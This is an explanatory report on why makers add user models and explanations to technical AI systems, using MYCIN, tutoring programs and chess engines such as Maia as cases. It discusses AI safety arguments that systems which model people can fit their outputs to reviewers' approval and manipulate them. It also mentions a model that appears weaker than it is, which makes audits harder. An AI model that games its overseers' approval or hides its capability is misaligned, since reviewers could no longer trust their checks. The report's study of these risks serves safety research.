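# Commercial and user pressure to give technical AI systems human-facing abilities

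## What a model of the user is, and why some designs leave it out

Many AI systems do technical work, such as playing chess, proving theorems, predicting the shapes of proteins, and writing computer code. In principle, such a system can do its job with very little information about people. Chess has fixed rules, a proof either holds or fails, and a protein folds the same way whoever asks about it. But the people who buy and use these systems usually also want to ask questions in ordinary words, learn the reasons for an answer, work through problems together with the machine, and get help with their other work from the same product. Each of these demands gives makers a reason to put information about people into the product.

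Giving software a model of its user is usually uncontroversial, but some AI safety researchers have argued that a very capable system would be easier to check, and worse at deceiving people, if it knew a lot about science and very little about humans. If customers consistently reject such systems, this plan is unlikely to work even if the engineering is sound.

A *technical system* is an AI system built for a scientific, mathematical or engineering task rather than for dealing with people. A *human model* is information inside an AI system that lets it predict what people think, want, do or approve of. A *user model* is a human model of the particular person, or kind of person, using the system. A *human-facing ability* is one whose success depends on a person's reaction, such as conversation, explanation or advice.

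### From an equation solver to a tutor

A program that receives the equation x + 38 = 62 and returns x = 24 needs only arithmetic. It has no user model and works equally well for a child, an accountant or another program.

If the user instead types, "Maya had some stamps, bought 38 more and now has 62. How many did she start with?", the product needs information about how people phrase things to turn those words into the equation. This information is already a human model, though a thin one that covers English speakers in general. The maker can keep it separate from the arithmetic. The *core* is the part of a product that does the technical work. A *language layer* is a separate component that turns the user's words into inputs for the core, and the core's outputs back into words. Here the core is the solver, which is unchanged.

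A tutor needs far more than a solver does. Suppose a pupil works out 62 − 38 and writes 36. The solver can establish only that 36 is wrong. A good teacher notices that the pupil has taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 8 − 2 and 6 − 3, regardless of which is on top. The teacher can then predict that the pupil will answer 34 to 71 − 45, where the right answer is 26, and will get 68 − 32 right.

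Programs could make such diagnoses by 1980. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) describe two of them, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, which their group had used on the subtraction tests of thousands of students. Saying that a pupil "has" a certain bug meant predicting which problems the pupil would get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. The researchers accepted that a bug existed only if it generated the answers to an entire test. Many bugs seemed to them to reflect mistaken beliefs about subtraction. For instance, some pupils borrow in every column, and Brown and VanLehn quote a suggestion that these pupils may have seen only examples that required borrowing.

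Other tutors keep a running estimate instead of a diagnosis. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s, the program stores the probability that the pupil has mastered each skill and revises it after every answer. Suppose the estimate for borrowing is 0.4, a pupil who has the skill slips one time in ten, and a pupil who lacks it guesses right one time in five. A correct answer then raises the estimate to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75, and the program adds a little more for what the pupil may have learned from the exercise. That number is a user model, stored in a file that a programmer can read.

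Most user models are harder to find. The survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024) traces the idea to the late 1970s, when the first systems had no separate component for it and mixed the code that dealt with the user in with everything else. Tutors built on large language models have largely returned to that design. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of such tutors and found an explicit model of the learner in only 20, and 14 of those used it to choose a later teaching step. The other 68 still held conversations with learners, but had no separate component for anything their language models picked up about them.

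Chen and colleagues looked for a user model inside an open chatbot, Llama-2-Chat-13B, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence of an internal user model. A re-analysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), then showed that a classifier given only the words and letter sequences of the conversations did about as well. It scored 98% for age, the same as the probe, and 97% for education, against the probe's 96%. The role-played users in the data had revealed these attributes in their wording. The probe scores therefore cannot establish whether the chatbot had a user model.

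A user model can also be hidden in the way a product uses what it remembers about its users. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that retains information about one person and assembles a different selection of it for each request. The user sees the assistant's answers and actions but not the selection. Whether a commercial product contains a user model therefore often has no clear answer, but it is usually possible to find out what the maker added and to which component.

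### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI safety researchers to put more effort into designs that do without human models. At the time, nearly all practical safety proposals relied on learning from human feedback or preferences in some form.

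Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a transit system. Engineers want a very capable AI system to design mass transit for a new city. They are not certain it is safe, so they run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to go ahead should depend largely on whether the system models humans. If it does not, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the system may have fitted its designs partly to what reviewers approve of, and their review will not show where approval and quality differ.

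Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all candidate designs are good and that every good design looks good. If a system has no information about reviewers, and one in ten of its bad designs looks good, a reviewer who sees a good-looking design can be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, sure that it is good. If the system has learned what reviewers like, and eight in ten of its bad designs look good, a reviewer who looks just as carefully can be only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%, sure.

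The engineers want an *independent audit*, a check on a system's output that the system could not have learned to pass by learning about the checker. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, summarized the essay in his Alignment Newsletter and compared human approval to a test set, the data that developers hold back from training. Approval can serve as a test set only as long as the system has not in effect trained on it.

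Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models does not make an audit fully independent. If engineers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again until something passes, they are selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts once per version of the system, not continually inside it. This matters for commercial products because a company that revises its product until customers are happy runs the same loop for many more rounds than a cautious team of engineers would allow.

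Their other main worry is manipulation. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. A system that can predict which mistake a reviewer will make has the information it would need to exploit that mistake. A fault in that system could therefore do damage that the same fault could not do in a system without the information. Faults of this kind do occur. In 2019 a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the training signal in a language model that was learning from human ratings. While the researchers slept, the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had marked lowest, which was a worse failure than random nonsense would have been.

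The essay is frank about the costs, and lists four difficulties.

- **Usefulness.** Even a system that had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would not obviously bring about a good future by itself. Someone has to turn what people want into tasks that make no reference to people.
- **Leakage.** Tasks carry information about whoever set them. A transit network is for passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about the puzzle's designer.
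- **Specification.** Written-out objectives nearly always omit something that people care about, which is why researchers would like machines to do what the user meant. Nobody knew how to automate that step without a human model.
- **Performance.** For some tasks the best method may be to copy parts of human thinking, and preferences may come along with the thinking.

Kumar and Garrabrant remark that designers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one, so they should probably settle the question early. Products seldom develop that way, because they gain features one at a time and no single feature looks like a decision to model humans.

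### Whether such a system could compete

Shah replied in the comments under the essay that avoiding human models necessarily loses a lot of performance. He argued that people want only a very small fraction of the things an AI system might do, and that each bit of information about what they want halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits pick out one behaviour in about a million. The most useful system will be the one that obtains and correctly interprets the most bits about what people want. But a system with all that information understands people well, so it has a human model, perhaps an implicit one, and removing the information would make the system less useful. Shah concluded that people would use other techniques unless there was very strong global coordination or a single developer was far enough ahead to accept building something less useful.

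This argument is persuasive for a general assistant but less so for a chess engine. The rules of chess and the instruction to win contain all the information the engine needs, and people wrote them down once, outside the machine. The argument gets stronger as the range of tasks widens and fewer of them have a written definition of success.

Hubinger (2020) considered the economics more directly in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. One proposal, "STEM AI", is to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use tools for inspecting its internals to make sure that it isn't modelling anything else. Hubinger asked two questions about competition. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether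 the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

He left the question of training open because it depended on how hard scientific problems would prove for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He called performance one of the biggest obstacles, because confining the system to science could massively limit its usefulness. But he also thought that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. A buyer who wants a cure for a disease may not care whether the system can hold a conversation. However, STEM AI would not help with research on making other AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on not modelling people at all.

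Hubinger's buyer wants the cure, but much of the pressure on technical products comes from people like the chemist who has to use the system every morning.

Garrabrant and Shah narrowed their disagreement in a discussion in February 2021. Shah now saw human modelling as a matter of degree that depends mostly on the task and less on the training method. He agreed that AI could do some scientific work with little information about people, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as proof. He also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he thought AI was unlikely to become good at scientific reasoning in general without learning from humans, because that is so much easier than discovering how to reason from scratch. Garrabrant had a new main reason for avoiding human modelling. He argued that overseers might one day be able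 to tell whether a system is working on physics or modelling people, but that distinguishing harmless modelling of people from manipulation looked close to hopeless.

When the transcript appeared, a reader asked why AI companies in a profit-driven economy would use any of these methods instead of whatever gave the best results fastest and cheapest. Shah answered that he hadn't brought up those incentives because he and Garrabrant both knew about them and probably agreed on roughly how strong they were.

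### Four demands and three ways to meet them

The incentives have taken four main forms in technical products. Users ask for *plain-language input* so they don't have to learn a notation, which is a commercial form of the specification problem. They ask for *explanation*, which works only if it fits what the listener already knows. They ask for *collaboration*, which requires a partner to anticipate what the other will do or accept. Users or the maker's sales department also ask for *breadth of product*. A tool that sells for one technical job is extended to related jobs, as coding tools were when they became chat assistants, and eventually some of those jobs are about people.

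A maker can respond by retraining the core, so that the component that does the technical work also learns from what people say, do or choose. The information about people then sits in the same place as the technical skill, and an audit of the output becomes less independent. The maker can instead leave the core alone and add a separate language layer. The layer may phrase a bad answer persuasively, but anyone who doubts the answer can inspect the core's output directly. The third option is to replace the core with a *general model*, a large language model trained on broad human text for many kinds of task. This is often the cheapest way to meet all four demands at once, and it brings in the most information about people, nearly all of it irrelevant to the technical job.

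The nine cases below range from a medical expert system of the 1970s to the coding agents of 2026, which carry out multi-step software tasks on their own. This report includes them because their makers, users or critics documented them well. People had little reason to write about a narrow tool that sold steadily and never gained conversational abilities, so these cases can show how the pressure affects a design but not how often it succeeds.

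## MYCIN: a medical expert system asked to explain itself

MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. A physician who suspects meningitis or a blood infection often has to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN was designed to suggest drugs that would work against the likely ones. It had about 450 rules, which described bacteria, drugs and patients but not the physician using the program. A few rules drew on everyday knowledge, for instance that a young man might be a military recruit living in crowded quarters where disease spreads.

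### From a question to a prescription

MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could establish the organism's identity and treated their conditions as further questions. It answered some of these using other rules and asked the physician the rest.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN asked because it was trying Rule 37. In English, the rule is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

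The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, the confidence that the conclusion deserves when every condition is certain. Here MYCIN had inferred the organism's oxygen needs with a certainty of only 0.8. The program multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its weakest condition, so if the physician answered "no", the family would get a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Rule 3 would then pick out the members of the family whose oxygen needs matched. When several rules supported the same organism, each one raised its certainty. In another example from the chapter, three rules in turn take the certainty of *E. coli* to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

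MYCIN chose drugs based on its list of likely organisms. For a meningococcal blood infection, it ranked penicillin first at 0.91, ampicillin next at 0.9 and tetracycline last at 0.4. It also checked for allergies, pregnancy and other reasons to avoid a drug.

### Good advice that went unused

MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in 1979, used ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, chosen by a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods. MYCIN prescribed treatment for each case, as did five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. The hospital's actual treatments made up a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

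The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, the resident got 45% and the student 30%. The best specialist, at 62.5%, was only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, and there were only ten cases, so the study is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The study also checked whether each treatment would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found, a measure that did not depend on the judges' approval. MYCIN's treatments would have worked in all ten cases, as would those of three of the five specialists.

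The judges saw no explanations, so their scores cover only the advice. But physicians never used MYCIN in routine care, and its makers had long suspected that physicians would refuse advice from a program that could not justify it. In 1980 the group surveyed physicians about this. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report 146 replies. Each physician rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

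The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with a score of 1.42, ahead of availability at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment scored −0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a dogmatic system, however accurate. They recommended explanations that were "understandable and persuasive", preferably adapted to what the user already knew.

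The sample was not typical of the profession. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 61 of the 149 other physicians approached replied. The survey measured what physicians said they would want, and nearly half of them had no experience with computers.

MYCIN itself is evidence against blaming missing explanations alone, because it had offered explanations since 1973. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN project, gives more mundane reasons. Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On a busy day, the session could take half an hour to an hour. Two medical experts were leaving the project, money for extending the rules was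 hard to find, and the researchers preferred to start a new system. They stopped active work in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made the rules outdated.

The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped with cancer chemotherapy and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in May 1981. It replaced a form that physicians already filled in by hand, and using it took five to seven minutes at the terminal. The group admits that it could not prove explanations would make a difference without a controlled study in a clinic, which it never ran with MYCIN.

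### Replaying the rules

MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter by the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that printed the LISP code of the rule under consideration. At their weekly meetings, the researchers noticed that an English version would tell a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with WHY and added another command, HOW. The group made these changes years before the survey, relying on its intuition about physicians.

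When a physician typed WHY at the fifteenth question, MYCIN displayed Rule 37 in English, listing the conditions already established separately from the one still undetermined. Typing WHY again showed the next level up in the reasoning, which was Rule 3 and the goal of identifying the organism. The physician could type HOW to move down a level and see how MYCIN had established a condition. For the organism's oxygen needs, it cited Rule 27 and its certainty of 0.8. For the finding that the organism was gram-negative, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

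MYCIN's explanations required a log and a set of templates. The log, which the researchers called the history tree, recorded every goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded. The templates turned rules into English, which was manageable because the rules combined only about 60 basic elements. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes the explanation program as separate from the consultation program. The explanation program was an early language layer that could report only what the consultation program had done.

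The explanation layer had no user model, so a professor and a first-year student who typed WHY at the same point got the same text. Users could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several steps at once, but they seldom did.

### A tutor that had to track its student

William Clancey, a member of the group, tried to teach medical students with the same rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, gave a student a case to solve and compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. According to *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, WHY and HOW were not enough because MYCIN was a passive teacher, and a student would have had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover how it reasoned. MYCIN also "contains no model of the user", so it could not adapt its answers to a user's competence or interests.

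GUIDON therefore kept what Clancey calls an *overlay model*, which represents the student's knowledge as a subset of the expert program's rules. Whenever the student had enough information to apply one of MYCIN's rules, GUIDON estimated whether they had drawn the rule's conclusion. The estimate depended on the rule's difficulty, the student's ability to establish its conditions, their stage of training and evidence from earlier sessions. If the student probably did not know the rule, GUIDON stated the evidence or asked a simple true-or-false question. Otherwise it asked harder questions designed to catch mistakes.

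This user model stayed outside the core. The teaching methods were separate rules, and MYCIN's medical rules did not change. But tracking the student was not enough, because the medical rules themselves turned out to be poor teaching material. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule didn't include this reason, so neither WHY nor HOW could show it. MYCIN also tried the rules for a given goal in the order the researchers had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number.

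Adding the missing reasons raises the problem of where to stop. The tetracycline explanation, for example, could go on into the chemistry of bonding. Clancey argues that the right stopping point depends on the explanation's purpose and on what the listener already knows.

Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, built a prototype that made this choice using a user model that was essentially one number, the user's rating of their own expertise from 1 to 10. Each medical concept also had a complexity score. For a user at level 3, the program explained that an overactive parathyroid gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. It left out the intermediate steps until the user asked for more detail. When a user at level 7 asked how the gland breaks down bone, the program answered in terms of bone-dissolving cells and cyclic AMP, a signalling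 molecule.

Clancey went further and rebuilt the medical program. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes the new version as a "psychological model" of diagnosis, intended to help a tutor interpret what students do. Teaching now shaped the core of the program, which had to represent how physicians think as well as the facts about disease. Clancey had noted that the best rules for reaching a diagnosis may not be the best ones for explaining it. Experts leave out intermediate reasoning because they do not need it for ordinary cases, and a student who always works through the causes solves problems slowly.

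### Explanation as a change in someone's model

A later group, working on robots and planning programs, defined explanation in terms of what the listener understands. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) observe that a plan can be the best one under the system's own model of the task and still puzzle someone who understands the task differently. Their example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. An operator who doesn't know this sees a pointless extra step. Telling the operator that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan sensible.

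Let M_R be the system's model of the task and M_H the person's. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) for the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The system's plan π\* has the lowest cost in its own model, so C(π\*, M_R) = C\*(M_R). An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into a new model M′. It is *complete* if C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′), meaning the plan also has the lowest cost in the person's corrected model. A program can search for the smallest complete explanation by trying corrections to the person's model and solving the planning problem again after each one.

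Suppose a route planner sends delivery drivers along a ring road. The table shows the planner's travel times in minutes and what two drivers believe the times to be. All the figures are invented.

| | Planner | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bridge | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Tunnel, driving | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Tunnel, queue at the toll | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Best route | Ring road, 20 | Bridge, 12 | Tunnel, 12 |

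Ana hasn't heard about the roadworks on the bridge. "The bridge takes 30 minutes" is a complete explanation for her, because the ring road, at 20 minutes, is now faster than the tunnel, at 22. Ben already knows about the bridge and still prefers the tunnel, so the same sentence doesn't help him. He needs to hear about the 13-minute queue, which raises his tunnel time to 25 minutes. Hearing only about the queue wouldn't help Ana, who would still take the bridge.

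Ana's explanation is also fragile. If a colleague later tells her, correctly, that driving through the tunnel takes only 12 minutes, the tunnel will look better than the ring road again. An explanation that mentions both the roadworks and the queue would be longer, but it would still hold after this correction. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation *monotonic*, meaning that no further true correction can undo it.

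In their definition, Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system already has the person's model, in the same format as its own, and that the person can plan as well as the machine. They acknowledge that in practice a system would have to learn the model. Even a correct model may not determine which explanation to give, because several can be equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that users value some of these more than others. A designer who wants to please users would have to model their preferences as well as their beliefs.

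This kind of explanation is also mathematically close to manipulation. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the system's own model. Without that restriction, the same search could return the smallest set of falsehoods that would make a person accept the plan.

### Whether a short explanation needs a user model

A complete trace, whether of MYCIN's rules, a chess engine's search or a formal proof, needs no user model. MYCIN's replays of its rules suited the researchers debugging it, who already knew what the rules meant, but helped students little. A short explanation has to leave things out, and what it can safely leave out depends on the reader, so it seems that any system that gives brief and useful explanations must contain a user model.

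That conclusion is too strong. In the route example, the planner could give everyone the three totals of 20, 30 and 25 minutes, and both drivers would understand. This works because there are only three routes. With thousands of streets, or 450 medical rules, somebody has to choose which ones to mention.

The user can choose what the system explains by asking a question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes planners that answer questions such as a driver's "Why not the tunnel?" by treating the question as a new constraint. The planner finds the best route through the tunnel and reports that it takes 25 minutes instead of 20. It has to interpret the question, but it doesn't need a model of the driver's beliefs, because the driver chose what to ask. Wallis and Shortliffe's expertise setting works similarly.

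A short explanation depends on information about its recipient, but the system doesn't have to infer or keep that information. This gives designers a workable way to keep knowledge about people out of the core system. It suits a physician who doubts one step of a recommendation, but not a student, because beginners often don't know which question would expose their mistake. Clancey built an active tutor for that reason.

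### What the law asks for

In the United States, explanation can determine whether medical software counts as a regulated device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists the conditions for the exemption. Makers can still sell software that doesn't meet them, but as a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the conditions in nonbinding guidance. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued on January 6.

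The fourth condition, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* says that, under the revision published in early January, the FDA expects developers to explain in plain language the software's logic, its data and methods, how they validated it, and its known limitations. The firm thinks this will make it harder for opaque machine-learning models to qualify.

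MYCIN's replays would have met part of this demand, since they showed the logic and the inputs, though not the validation or the medical reasons behind the rules. A maker can meet the condition with one account written for the kind of professional who will use the product, without modeling the individual physician. Tailoring the account to each physician could even work against the condition's purpose, since a physician's review is no longer independent once the software has learned which arguments that physician finds convincing.

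The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply comprehensible instructions. It also gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Whether an explanation is meaningful depends partly on who receives it, so the duty to explain comes closer than the American condition to requiring some tailoring to the recipient. But that duty falls on the organisation, and a staff member who knows the case can write the explanation even if the AI system has no model of the person who asked.

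## Chess engines: from strongest move to usable partner

MYCIN took its rules from physicians, so it was built on human reasoning. Chess offers a cleaner test of whether technical skill needs information about people, because some of the strongest engines learn from no human games. In *self-play*, a program that has only the rules plays against itself, at first with random moves. It uses these games to train a neural network to predict which moves its search will prefer and which side will win. The improved network then guides the next round of games, and the cycle repeats.

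DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that it overtook Stockfish, a champion engine, after four hours of training. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and lost none, though critics disputed the conditions. It also discovered the twelve most popular human openings on its own. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine built on the same method. Stockfish at that time relied on evaluation rules from human experts, which described features of positions, such as an exposed king, rather than players.

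### What players wanted besides the best move

Chess engines have been stronger than the best human players since about 2005, and people play more chess than ever. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that playing against engines became less fun and less instructive as they improved. Chess websites responded by weakening the engines, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search.

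Engine advice was also hard to use. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues observe in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) that players often adopt a move an engine recommends and then cannot follow it up. The move is best only if the player also makes the next several moves the engine would make.

Players also wanted engines to give reasons. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said in an interview that people can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why".

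### Maia: predicting what a person will play

A weakened engine may lose as often as a weak player, but it doesn't lose in the same way. To measure the difference, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took positions from games on Lichess, a free chess website, and counted how often an engine chose the move that the person had played. They used nine test sets, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time.)

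Stockfish matched 33 to 41% of the human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the versions that searched furthest ahead best predicted players at almost every level. Limiting Stockfish's search therefore makes it easier to beat without making it play like a weaker person. Leela matched up to 46% of the moves, but no version of it was tuned to a particular level of player.

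The researchers then built Maia with the same type of network as AlphaZero, but trained it to predict a person's next move instead of the move most likely to win. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band. Maia does not search ahead, because searching lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Its accuracy ranged from 46% to 52.9%, and each version did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia is almost purely a user model, since it predicts what a certain kind of player will do, including their mistakes.

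*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine copies with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The network predicted human moves with an average accuracy of 53.3%, against 51.4% for the best original Maia, 44.5% for Leela and 40.4% for Stockfish. Its predictions also changed more smoothly with rating, which a teaching program needs because people improve gradually. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale, compared with 1% for the original.

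Tang and colleagues also tested demand by randomly assigning Lichess players to play Maia-2 or the original Maia. Players asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time against Maia-2 and 40.3% against the original. Better prediction of human moves evidently made little difference to whether people wanted another game. The experiment did not include a weakened Stockfish, so it does not show how much players prefer a humanlike opponent to a conventional engine.

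*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, an engine designed to give people opponents of the right strength. Allie learned only from human games and also imitates how long people think and when they resign. Against people rated from 1000 to 2600, it stayed within 49 rating points of its opponents' level on average.

The current leader is Maia-3. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same fast games as its predecessors, and it predicted 57.1% of moves, against 55.9% for Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, an early general model, scored 53.7%, but it had an advantage over Maia-2 because it had the earlier moves of each game to work from, while Maia-2 had only the current position. Still, GPT-3.5 had learned to predict players' moves fairly well without anyone designing it for that purpose. More recently,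 *UniMaia* (2026) connected a humanlike chess network to plain-language prompts, so that users can describe the kind of player they want.

None of these programs can come close to 100%, because even the same person doesn't always play the same move in the same position.

A model of a weak player also encodes more information about chess than its play suggests. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Using probes, the researchers read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every rating. That result is weak evidence by itself, since each concept follows from the arrangement of the pieces, which the network has to represent anyway. But when the researchers retrained only the network's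 last layer to give the correct moves, its best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

Maia-2 could already solve the positions at a high setting, so the retraining recovered an existing ability. But anyone who judged the network by its low-rated games would have missed that ability. This makes human models harder to audit, because a system that can imitate a less capable person can look less capable than it is.

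### A partner that expects mistakes

Maia can predict what a player will probably do next, but choosing a good move for that player's partner takes more than that prediction. Hamade and colleagues built three agents to choose such moves and tested them in two games played by teams of a strong senior and a weak junior. In the main experiments, the junior on both teams was the Maia trained on players rated 1100, who are at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing team's senior was a small version of Leela that still played at a superhuman level, with a rating of about 3050.

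In the *tag team* game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, and the two cannot consult, so the senior may start an attack that the junior has to finish. In *hand and brain*, which people also play for fun, the senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior is the hand and decides which knight to move and where. Hikaru Nakamura, a grandmaster, has said that when he plays the brain he often picks inferior moves because they suit his partner better.

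The *tree* agent is Maia with a search added. The search assumes that everyone plays like Maia, and it uses no superhuman engine. The *expector* uses a model of each of the other players to predict what they are likely to do over the next two moves, then uses Leela to evaluate the resulting positions. The *attuned* agent is Leela's own network after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia, so its information about the weak partner is stored in the core network.

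The table gives each agent's score, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% means the sides are level. In the last row, Maia itself takes the senior's place. The ordinary-chess figures are for the tag-team versions of the agents.

| Senior | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 55–56% | 14.0% |
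| Attuned | 55.0% | about 55–56% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The expector beat Leela's team comfortably in the tag game but lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess. Its decision rule explains both results.

When the expector is about to move, two coin tosses will decide which opponent replies and which partner makes its own side's next move, so there are four equally likely sequences. For each candidate move *m* and sequence *s*, the expector estimates *w*(*m*, *s*), its side's chance of winning after those two moves. It then chooses the move with the highest average, ¼ Σ *w*(*m*, *s*). The example below uses three candidate moves and invented percentages.

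| Opponents' reply, then own side's move | Sharp attack | Quiet move | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, then expector | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Leela, then Maia | 40 | 62 | 54 |
| Maia, then expector | 84 | 78 | 92 |
| Maia, then Maia | 44 | 70 | 86 |
| Average | 62 | 70 | 73 |

An engine that assumes strong play from everyone uses only the first row and chooses the attack. The expector predicts that Maia would probably mishandle the attack and that the opposing Maia would probably fall into the trap, so it chooses the trap. The same choice would lose 20 percentage points in ordinary chess, where the opponent is always Leela.

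The example also shows that the rule does not distinguish between helping a partner and exploiting an opponent. Hamade and colleagues tested the two separately. One variant assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' reply, so it could gain only by helping its partner. In the example it would average the first two rows and choose the quiet move. This variant scored 57.0% in the tag game. Another looked only as far as the opponents' reply, so it could gain only by setting traps, and it did better, scoring 62.5%. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that modelling people is close to manipulating them applies directly here, because the same predictions of Maia's mistakes served both purposes.

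A good partner needed both strength and information about the junior. The agents' results in ordinary chess rule out the possibility that they succeeded just by being stronger players than Leela. Another possible explanation is that Leela plays so unusually that any weaker senior more like Maia would make a better partner. But then Maia itself should have been an excellent senior, and it scored only 7.5% in the tag game and 27.5% in hand and brain.

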